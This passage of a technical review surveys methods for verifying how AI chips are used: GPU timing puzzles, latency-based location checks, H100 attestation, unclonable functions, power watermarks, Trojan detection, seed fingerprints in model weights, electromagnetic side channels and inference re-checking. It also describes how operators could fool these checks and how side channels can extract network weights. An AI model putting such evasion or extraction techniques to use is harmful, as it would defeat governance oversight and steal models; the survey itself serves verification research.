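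| Probe | GPU | No other work | With a 1.1-billion-parameter model | With a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Nvidia T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Sequential delay function | Nvidia T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | Nvidia H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

In the hash puzzle, the GPU must find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number below some target. No method is better than guessing, so the GPU may need many attempts, but the verifier can check an answer at once. The solving time depends partly on luck and follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. An idle T4 that averages 19 seconds will take longer than 51.6 seconds on about one puzzle in 15, so a single slow answer is weak evidence and the verifier needs to time many puzzles.

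A sequential delay function removes luck from the solving time. The GPU repeatedly squares a large number, and each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up a chain. In one test with 256 chains running in parallel, the time averaged 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018. One timing is therefore enough to detect a competing program, but not to judge its size. A version of Llama 2 using 12 gigabytes of memory slowed the puzzle to 6.0 seconds, while a model using 2 gigabytes slowed it to 6.9 seconds. The delay depends on which circuits the other program uses, and this puzzle does not use the tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

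The matrix multiplication probe does use them. Its matrices have 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier can check whether C = AB without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Each check has at most a one in two chance of missing a wrong answer. Monfared and colleagues used five checks, which cuts this to at most 1 in 32 and still takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Running a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the probe roughly doubled the solving time, to 4.7 seconds.

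In all these tests, the language model kept running while the GPU solved the puzzle. An operator who wanted to hide the model could pause it when a puzzle arrived and restart it afterwards. To prevent this, the verifier has to send puzzles almost continuously, which uses power and noticeably slows legitimate work.

The fourth probe avoids most of that overhead by testing memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and then, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that needs data from all over it. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, this added more than 350 milliseconds, compared with roughly 1 millisecond of jitter on the network used for a remote test. Pausing other work when the request arrives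 doesn't help the operator, who would still have to copy the test data back before answering.

The probe detects only programs that need the memory its test data occupies. The test data left 36 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes free. Models of 2 and 9 gigabytes fitted in that space, but a 48-gigabyte model pushed out some of the test data, which made the reply late. The probe hardly affected power use or speed in the tests, but an operator would have to give up most of the GPU's memory to it. It therefore seems better suited to confirming that a chip is idle, or doing only small jobs, than to monitoring one in full use.

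An operator could also send the puzzles to another chip. Monfared and colleagues propose detecting this from tiny rounding errors in the GPU's arithmetic, which differ between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model. A spare H100 could therefore answer for a busy one, a limitation the researchers accept. Challenging every declared GPU at the same moment would stop one spare from answering for several, but undeclared GPUs could still help.

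Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". They set no alarm thresholds and report no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. A late answer is clearly more likely when a GPU is busy, but a verifier cannot yet estimate how much more likely in a real data centre, where permitted work also makes GPUs busy.

### Checking where a chip is

A distance limit can help show which country a chip is in, but it cannot single out one chip in a data centre. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the verifier and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres of fibre away. This rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need a round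 trip of at least 26 milliseconds, but not Malaysia or Indonesia, since parts of both are within 400 kilometres. For a strict limit, the verifier should allow 150 kilometres per millisecond, because radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light.

A fast reply shows that whatever answered is nearby, whereas a slow one might be due to distance, network congestion or an indirect cable route. To confirm that a chip is in a particular region, the verifier needs a server close to the chip. Replies to several servers can narrow the area.

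A long computation would make the distance estimate too imprecise, as with Parno's slow TPMs. The 0.9-millisecond standard deviation of SAGE's checksum corresponds to 90 kilometres of fibre, and the sequential delay function's 18 milliseconds to 1,800 kilometres. Monfared and colleagues suggest that their probes could one day detect false location claims, but do not test this. A practical location check would instead request a quick signature from the chip, made with the chip's own key. The reply would show roughly where the key is, and where the chip is if nobody has extracted the key, but not what the chip is computing.

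Interest in location checks comes mainly from US export controls on advanced AI chips, which smugglers have evaded by shipping chips through third countries. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on exported chips covered by the controls. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, so the software could help honest owners track their chips but would not expose smugglers who chose not to install it.

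## Establishing that the chip itself is genuine

A chip needs a private key that no other device holds, both to sign its answer to a location check and to prove that it is genuine. Nvidia's H100 has such a key as part of confidential computing, a feature meant to stop cloud companies from reading their customers' data. The customer's programs run in an enclave, a part of the server that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Before sending the GPU any data, the customer's software checks that the GPU is a real Nvidia GPU in a safe state.

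### From factory key to signed report

As Nertney describes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys every other copy of the private one. From then on, only that chip should be able to produce signatures that match the public key. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, used patents, public documents and experiments with Nvidia's driver to work out what happens next:

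1. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip loads Nvidia's firmware (the chip's internal control software) and checks Nvidia's signature on it.
2. The chip takes measurements, which are digests of its firmware, its settings and some of its security fuses. It uses the fuse measurements to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation keys, and signs a certificate for them with its factory key.
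3. The verifier sends a random number.
4. The GPU puts this number and 64 measurement records into a report, signs it with the private attestation key, and returns it.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them have been revoked. The verifier uses their own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
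6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.

Step 1 blocks firmware that Nvidia did not sign. The report also lets the verifier reject old firmware, which can be genuinely signed and still have a known security hole.

The measurements cover the firmware and a selection of important settings. They don't cover every register and every byte of memory, because these change with each program and nobody could produce reference values for them all. The report therefore does not identify the program or the neural network, and it would look the same whether the GPU went on to train a model, answer users' questions or sit idle. Monfared and colleagues make the same point about attestation in general, which is why they turned to timing puzzles.

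The GPU's signature does not authenticate the rest of the server either. Intel's attestation service for such systems collects the evidence for the enclave and the GPU separately. Two valid signatures do not by themselves prove that the enclave is running on the same machine as the GPU, so the relay problem that Parno described for security chips applies here too.

Confidential computing also removes some evidence. Nertney explains that the H100 disables its performance counters in this mode, because they could reveal what a customer is doing, and limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health. A verifier currently cannot get both a signed report and detailed on-chip telemetry in full, but an off-chip sensor avoids this conflict.

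Nvidia supplies the key, the firmware, the list of correct measurements and the revocation service. A verifier can run the check without Nvidia's online service, but then might not learn that Nvidia has revoked a certificate. Much of the design is also secret. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors inside the GPU produces the report, because one of Nvidia's presentations contradicts its patents. An American regulator may be willing to trust Nvidia this far, but a foreign government that suspects a back door would learn only that the chip is running what Nvidia intended.

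### When the owner can open the server

According to Nertney, the H100 is designed to counter basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the GPU and the CPU, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues describe one such sophisticated attack, which involves opening the GPU's package and probing the link between its processor and memory. The designers considered this so impractical that they left the memory inside the package unencrypted.

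In 2025, three attacks on server enclaves, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, showed that an owner with physical access to a server can extract or get around the keys its attestation depends on. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design the affected processors to resist physical attacks of this kind.

This is a reasonable position for customers who broadly trust their cloud company and want protection against hackers and the occasional dishonest employee. It is much less reassuring to a verifier whose suspect owns the server and can work on it in private for months. Nvidia could revoke a stolen key, but only if somebody noticed the theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. One option is an enclosure that erases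 the keys when opened.

### Identifying a chip by its manufacturing flaws

Another option is to identify a chip by the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves between its transistors, instead of by a stored key. No two chips have exactly the same differences, and a physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns them into a response specific to that chip. One common design uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on a slight mismatch between its two halves. Another design uses ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose signal flips back and forth at a rate that varies slightly from one loop to the next.

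The verifier needs to enrol the chip while it is in trusted hands, ideally at the factory. This means sending it many challenges, such as which pairs of oscillators to compare, and recording the responses. To check the chip later, the verifier sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the recorded one. It uses each challenge for only one check, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.

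Responses are noisy because temperature, voltage and ageing affect the circuit. In *Physical Unclonable Functions for Device Authentication and Secret Key Generation* (2007), Suh and Devadas tested ring oscillators on 15 reprogrammable chips of the same type. Two chips' 128-bit responses to the same challenge differed in about 46% of their bits on average, while a single chip's responses differed in about 0.5%, even when its temperature and voltage changed. The right chip's response would therefore typically have about one wrong bit, and a different chip's would have about 59. A verifier could tolerate ten wrong bits and still have almost no chance of accepting the wrong chip.

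A cryptographic key is less forgiving, because one wrong bit makes it useless. To derive a key from a noisy response, the chip needs error correction. At enrolment, the manufacturer picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code and stores the helper data

h = w ⊕ c

where w is the original response and ⊕ means flipping each bit of w wherever c has a 1. Later, the chip measures a slightly different response w′ and computes

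w′ ⊕ h = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′)

The result is the codeword c with errors exactly where the two responses differ. If there are few enough errors, the code can correct them and recover c. The chip then combines c with h to recover the original response w, and computes its key from w. The helper data doesn't need to be secret if the response is unpredictable enough.

Suppose each memory cell has a 5% chance of giving the wrong value. The simplest code represents each bit of a 128-bit key with several cells and takes a majority vote. With seven cells per bit, the chip would still get the key wrong about once in 40 attempts. With fifteen, it would get the key wrong about once in 43,000 attempts, but the key would need 1,920 cells. Practical designs use more efficient codes.

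The key does not exist while the power is off, so an attacker cannot read it out of fuses, but it does exist while the chip is using it. "Unclonable" is also too strong a word. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues trained a program on 18,050 challenges and responses from a simulated circuit of a popular type. In under a second, the program learned to predict the circuit's other responses with 99.9% accuracy, so an attacker could have used the program in place of the circuit. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues used a focused beam of ions to alter one chip until its memory cells gave the same start-up pattern as another's.

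Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, apply the idea to GPUs. They propose replacing the key in location checks with a fingerprint of the hardware, because an owner with physical access might extract the key. In small tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A regulator may need to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which is much harder because a larger group is more likely to include chips with similar fingerprints.

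Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the chip. The fingerprint comes from manufacturing differences that exist before anyone loads a program, and the circuit gives the same response whatever the chip runs afterwards. An inspector could use it to check that the GPU in a rack is the same one as last year, but not to find out what that GPU computed in between.

### A circuit that announces itself in the power trace

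A designer can also make a component give off a recognisable signal whenever it is running. In *Side-channel based Watermarks for Integrated Circuits* (2010), Becker, Kasper and colleagues proposed this as a way to catch companies that copy chip designs. They added a small circuit that generates a known sequence of 0s and 1s, and another that draws a little extra power on each 1. The extra power is far smaller than the chip's normal fluctuations, so it looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the sequence. The design's owner can detect it by correlating the chip's power use with the sequence.

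If the code s takes the values +1 and −1, the i-th power reading is

pᵢ = m + a·sᵢ + nᵢ

where m is the average power, a is the size of the watermark, and nᵢ is everything else the chip is doing, with a standard deviation of σ. The verifier multiplies each reading's deviation from the average by the matching value of the code and adds up the results. The watermark's contributions all have the same sign and accumulate, while the rest mostly cancels out. For a watermark much smaller than the noise, the correlation is about a/σ. With the wrong code, or with no watermark, it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of readings. To get a result z standard deviations above chance, the verifier needs about

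N = (zσ/a)²

Suppose a GPU's power draw fluctuates by 50 watts and the watermark is 0.05 watts, a thousand times smaller. Detecting the watermark at five standard deviations above chance would take 25 million readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's coil could collect these in 2.5 seconds and PowerSensor3 in about 21 minutes, if the designer matched the speed of the code to the sensor. Real GPU workloads have strong rhythms, so successive readings are not independent and the verifier might need more of them. A code that looks random helps because it correlates only weakly with those rhythms.

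A verifier who finds the watermark can directly identify which part of the chip is active, provided that nothing else can produce the same signal. With most side channels, the verifier has to infer this from a general pattern.

The watermark's original purpose, detecting stolen designs, did not require it to be hard to forge. A company that has stolen a design wants to remove the watermark, and hiding it in the noise makes that difficult. An operator trying to deceive a verifier would instead want to add the watermark where it does not belong. If the code is fixed, anybody who learns it can easily reproduce the watermark with any circuit or program that can vary its power draw. Hiding the code in noise gives little protection against an operator who can leave the rest of the chip idle and measure the watermark almost alone.

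To stop imitation, the verifier could send a fresh random number and have the component derive a new code from it using a secret key. An imitator would then need the key, which an attacker might physically extract from the component. Becker and colleagues' second design makes the signal depend on the data the component is processing. A verifier who knows the data can predict the signal, and an imitator would need both the data and the rule for turning them into a code. Becker and colleagues also suggested making the watermark programmable so that it could transmit a digital signature.

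The designer also has to tie the code generator to the circuit it authenticates, for example by having the same control signal switch both on. Otherwise a genuine component could transmit its code while otherwise idle. Even then, a watermark on a GPU's matrix multiplication circuits would show that they were running, but not whether they were being used to train a model or answer questions.

### Circuits that should not be there

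A chip with a genuine key can still contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious addition made during design or manufacture. The Trojan might leak keys, falsify measurements, or work with a doctored neural network, as in the HAMLOCK attack. Attestation does not detect Trojans because it measures firmware and settings rather than circuits.

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir et al., 2007) proposed using side channels to detect Trojans. The verifier takes a few chips from a batch, runs test inputs on them, and records their power draw or emissions. The verifier then takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain nothing unexpected. The recordings become the reference for testing the remaining chips, which don't have to be taken apart.

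The main difficulty is that signals from genuine chips also vary, often by more than a small Trojan would change them. Agrawal and colleagues used statistics to find features of the signal that hardly differ between genuine chips, and looked for Trojans there. In simulations, they detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if the smallest detectable Trojan were still one ten-thousandth of the chip, it would have 8 million transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed security block that could check a licence using fewer than 40,000. A circuit of that size can therefore do something useful while being 200 times too small to detect. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how engineers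 design the chips. A Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger is even harder to find, because it may do almost nothing during the test.

Imaging does not depend on the Trojan being active. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four chips that contained no Trojans. To simulate tampering, one team made small changes to the design files of the finished chips, so that the two no longer matched. A second team photographed the chips with an electron microscope, compared the images with the altered files, and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and somebody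 would have to look at each one. Nvidia's H100 uses a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres, so its features are smaller and far more numerous.

Some alterations add no circuitry. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues weakened a random number generator based on an Intel design by changing only the impurities that determine how the silicon in certain transistors conducts. The wiring and the number of transistors stayed the same, so ordinary optical inspection would have missed the change. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

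Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so it provides direct evidence only about chips that can no longer be used. If an attacker has altered every chip in a batch, dismantling one is enough in principle to detect the change. If the attacker has altered 1% of them, the verifier has to destroy about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. Side-channel comparison is meant to avoid destroying so many chips, but it needs a verified sample to start from, because chips that all contain the same Trojan will match each other.

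In *TeSR* (2011), Narasimhan, Wang and colleagues avoided the need for a reference chip by comparing a chip with itself. They had it repeat the same operations at different times and looked for differences in its current, so manufacturing variation cancelled out. This method catches only Trojans whose activity changes between the repetitions, such as one with a counter that advances towards its trigger.

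Comparing a chip with its design files also requires trusting those files. A regulator with Nvidia's cooperation could compare a chip with the design that Nvidia sent to the factory. But a government that suspects Nvidia itself would have to search the design for back doors, because the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

### Traces of the hardware in published weights

All these methods require access to the chip. A verifier who has only the finished model can sometimes find evidence about the hardware in its weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue used this approach and found evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had created six models using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

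Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. A GPU splits the work among many parallel workers, each of which fills widely spaced positions. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, sets the number of workers according to how many processor blocks the GPU has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 workers per block for large sets of weights.

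| Chips | Processor blocks | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper generation) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of a model's weights but leaves some almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these weights. With so many attempts, he expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 standard deviations. The best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations.

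He then tried to recreate the numbers on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. An H100 reproduced the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3, but neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. Changing the seed by one also broke the match.

DePue also checked his method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. If those models are typical, this rules out an error rate above about 12%, with 95% confidence. The evidence for an individual model can be much stronger, particularly when a physical chip has reproduced its weights.

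The method counts workers, so it cannot distinguish chips that use the same number. An AMD MI300X has 304 processor blocks, and with only 148 or 152 of them switched on, it produced the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue could rule out AMD chips because they calculate some of the numbers slightly differently from Nvidia chips. Of the 377 surviving values for which AMD and Nvidia chips give different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not do this for the other five models, but thought it very unlikely that anybody had configured a whole cluster of AMD chips this way.

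Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by mid-November no outside group had repeated all of DePue's tests on physical chips, although DePue had said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results.

A match shows which type of chip generated the starting values, not which chips did the training. Generating those values is a very small part of the total work, and a developer can copy them to other hardware before training begins. It would be odd to start a model on Blackwell chips and then train it on something slower, so the match makes training on Blackwell more likely. DePue presents the match as support for that conclusion rather than proof. The chips could have been in a data centre outside China, and nobody can tell from the weights who owned the chips or whether anyone broke export rules.

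Later models can inherit traces from earlier ones. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be Kimi K3 with additional training, so the six models may come from only five separate starting points. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches a B200 or B300.

These developers probably did not know that their weights contained this evidence. Now that they know, they could generate the starting values on an older GPU or an ordinary processor. The method will therefore be more useful for existing models than for future ones whose developers have something to hide. A missing trace is not evidence of cheating either, since many models may not preserve enough of their starting values. DePue found no trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example.

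### Rounding errors in a model's outputs

A model's outputs can provide evidence about the chip that produced them, even if a different chip started the model. Chips round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds down to 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different GPU types and software versions split up long sums differently.

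Cankaya (2025), in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, ran models in dozens of setups to see whether differences in the results were random. In nearly all cases, repeating a computation in the same setup gave the same result down to the last bit. Changing the setup often changed the result in a consistent way, so the pattern could serve as a fingerprint of the hardware and software together.

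Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used such differences to identify GPUs in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024). They could distinguish GPU types with 84% to 100% accuracy when they had access to the model's internal numbers, but their accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing when they had only the model's answers. Most rounding errors are too small to change which word a model chooses, so a verifier who sees only text loses most of the evidence.

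Rounding also depends on factors other than hardware. In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, Ronan (2026) studied Qwen3 models on Blackwell GPUs with the random choice of words turned off, a setting widely treated as repeatable. He traced differences in the outputs to the device, the order of the requests, stored compiled code and the state of the server. To identify the chip, a verifier therefore needs the operator to record these other conditions and must reproduce them when rerunning the computation.

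An exact match between the verifier's copy and the operator's internal numbers is good evidence that the operator used the declared type of GPU and software. An operator could still imitate another chip's rounding by adding numbers in the same order, but this would probably slow the work down considerably. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the declaration was false, because an honest operator may have failed to record something that affected the numbers. Neither result can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

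## Identifying which neural network ran

A neural network has an architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and weights. Retraining an open model to answer questions it used to refuse changes the weights but can leave the architecture unchanged. A verifier therefore needs evidence about the weights to tell which model ran, but a chip's emissions mostly carry information about the architecture.

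### Layers in the trace

A GPU runs a neural network layer by layer, and each type of layer uses the arithmetic circuits and memory differently. A side-channel trace of one run is therefore a series of segments with different shapes. Anyone with a similar GPU can run known layers on it, record their shapes, and search for them in another machine's trace.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) studied how signals from a GPU's power cable reveal the network it is running, using a $3 induction sensor. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) recovered layer settings from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, with 99.91% accuracy. Both methods needed a sensor right next to the hardware.

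Zhan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022) that the memory clocks of ordinary GPUs give off radio signals that an antenna can pick up more than 6 metres away. They used the signals to work out which web pages someone was visiting. In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues applied the discovery to neural networks. The clock signal gets stronger and weaker as the GPU reads and writes memory, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave.

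Liang and colleagues placed an antenna 2 metres from an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer card, and could pick out most layers of two image-recognition networks in the signal by eye. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, appeared as a burst, then an arc, then a gap. The length of this segment helped to identify the layer's settings. For one input size, a layer with 64 filters of 3×3 pixels lasted about 27,500 samples, and one with 64 filters of 5×5 pixels about 101,500. The method also worked through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. The researchers gave no accuracy figure, had trouble with very short layers, and could not recover any weights.

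In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues describe ModelSpy, a system that uses a trained neural network to label each moment of a trace with a layer type. They tested it on five consumer GPUs and 260 architectures that were not in its training data. With the antenna 1 metre away, it labelled 97.6% of moments correctly. On one of the cards, accuracy was 96.0% to 96.3% through wood, concrete and glass walls, but it fell with distance, to 86.7% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres. Recording a run took 0.12 seconds on average.

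Each moment counts equally in these percentages, so long layers dominate them. Xiao and colleagues also compared the recovered list of layers with the true one. Correcting the recovered list took edits equal to 14% of its length on average, and 20% for the network ResNet-101. Accuracy averaged about 70% when they trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, so a verifier would want reference recordings from the same type of GPU.

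An operator can also falsify the pattern. As defences against thieves, Liang and colleagues suggest inserting short layers that do nothing, or running a second network on the same GPU. An operator could use the same methods to hide an undeclared model.

### Testing a weight against many traces

Weights leave a much fainter signal because the chip goes through the same steps whatever their values. The values affect only how many bits flip, and correlation analysis recovers a weight from this effect.

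Suppose an attacker knows that a chip multiplied 3 by an unknown weight and stored the answer in a register that previously held zero. A weight of 4 would give 12, or 1100 in binary, and flip two bits, while a weight of 5 would give 15, or 1111, and flip four. The attacker makes this prediction for every possible weight and every input, then correlates each weight's predictions with the measured signal. One trace is too noisy to identify the weight, but over many traces the true weight should give the highest correlation.

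The *BarraCUDA* attack used this method on a GPU's general-purpose circuits. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended it to tensor cores. These use the same weight in many calculations at once, so the researchers predicted the total number of bit flips:

P = Σ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ is the old content of register i, sᵢ′ is the new content, and HD is the number of bits in which they differ. In the first target, the sum covered 16 results calculated in parallel.

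Horvath and colleagues attacked a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, while it ran a two-layer image network. With a probe at the surface of the chip, they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, using about 100,000 traces on average. They had to choose the inputs because each stored result depended on four weights. Setting three of the four inputs to zero left only one weight to guess, which cut the number of possibilities from about 4.3 billion to 256.

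The researchers then placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, with glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. Among 5,106 candidate values, the true one ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

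### Confirming a model the verifier already has

A verifier who holds the declared model only has to check whether the signal fits it, which is much easier than recovering every weight, as a thief must. The verifier already knows the seven neighbouring weights and can test many weights against the same traces. They can also calculate the inputs to every layer, which a thief cannot do without first recovering the layers before it. In the RTX 4090 experiment, an unrelated value would have only about a 1 in 425 chance of ranking in the top 12, so even the worst of the three results would be useful evidence for a declared weight.

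An operator might declare one model but run another with the same architecture and separately trained weights. Methods that recover the architecture are almost useless here, because both models have layers of the same sizes in the same order. Correlation analysis could in principle distinguish the models, because most of the predicted bit flips would differ. If the operator has only fine-tuned the declared model (trained it a little further), the new weights are close to the old ones, so the verifier's predictions would be nearly right for the altered model too. Telling the two apart would then probably take far more traces.

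In the closest experiment, also from *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues kept one of Llama's weights fixed in some runs and set it randomly in others. Over 300,000 traces, the two groups of recordings differed measurably, in one case with the antenna 25 centimetres away. Changing a single weight can therefore affect the signal. But fine-tuning may change a weight much less than setting it randomly does, and the researchers had recordings of both versions from the same card. A verifier would have to compare recordings from the operator's card with a calculation or with recordings from a different card.

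None of these experiments used emissions to separate two models with the same architecture on a data-centre GPU. That would probably be harder because an H100 has 132 working processor blocks adding noise, compared with the Jetson's eight, and many other GPUs may be close by. Collecting the traces is also a practical problem. Ordinary users don't send the same request 500 times, and a verifier who asks for a special test run gives the operator a chance to load the declared model just for the test.

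### The rhythm of a model's answers

A language model usually sends each token as soon as it is generated, so an outsider can time the gaps between tokens without going near the chip. A larger model generally takes longer per token because the GPU has more weights to fetch. The hardware, the software and the number of other users also affect the gaps.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud*, credit an earlier paper, *LLMs Have Rhythm*, with identifying models from their network traffic. In their own test, they ran ten open models on a server with H100 GPUs and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. Their classifier used only the timing, size and direction of encrypted packets. It identified the right model 97.7% of the time, averaged over the ten models.

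Two of the ten models were Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, which appears to be the same network with additional training. An average accuracy of 97.7% means that the ten models' error rates add up to 23 percentage points, so even if all the errors were on these two, the classifier would still have recognised them 88.5% of the time on average. It could therefore mostly distinguish two sets of weights on a data-centre GPU, but it used packets rather than the GPU's emissions. This probably worked because the two models write different answers, and the length and wording of an answer affect the packets.

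A model's timing fingerprint depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes an experiment in which packet timing showed whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. Some packets also held several tokens, which obscures the timing of individual tokens. Pouryousef and colleagues found that rewording the prompts weakened their model fingerprints but did not remove them.

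The classifier's task was also easier than a verifier's would be, because it only had to choose among the ten models it was trained on. It would label any other model as one of those ten. Timing can also be faked easily if the operator secretly runs a smaller, faster model, because the operator can hold back each token until the declared model would have sent it. This does not work if the secret model is slower than the declared one.

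### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier with a copy of the model can also check the results directly by rerunning some of the requests and comparing the outputs. Because of rounding, outputs from different hardware may not match exactly even when the model is the same, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves a short record during inference. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer and compresses them, with their positions, into 258 bytes. The verifier later feeds the prompt and the finished answer through their own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the answer again.

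The verifier then counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 mismatches, and also limit the differences in the remaining digits. They found at most 28 mismatches when they ran the same model with different GPUs and software, at least 67 when they secretly told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 when they used a different model. The method made no errors in their tests, but they didn't compare models with the same architecture and different weights. They warn that slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

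Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, came closer to the hard case. Their main method needs only the text of the answer and the seed for the random numbers used to generate it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds some randomness before choosing:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting for how random the choice should be. The software picks the token with the highest z. A verifier with the same model and seed should therefore pick the same token, and did so more than 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the verifier calculates

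δ = z(verifier's token) − z(operator's token)

If the verifier's token scored 12.40 and the operator's scored 12.38, rounding could easily have reversed their order. If the operator's scored only 9, rounding is a poor explanation. The verifier caps extreme values of this gap, δ, averages it over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs.

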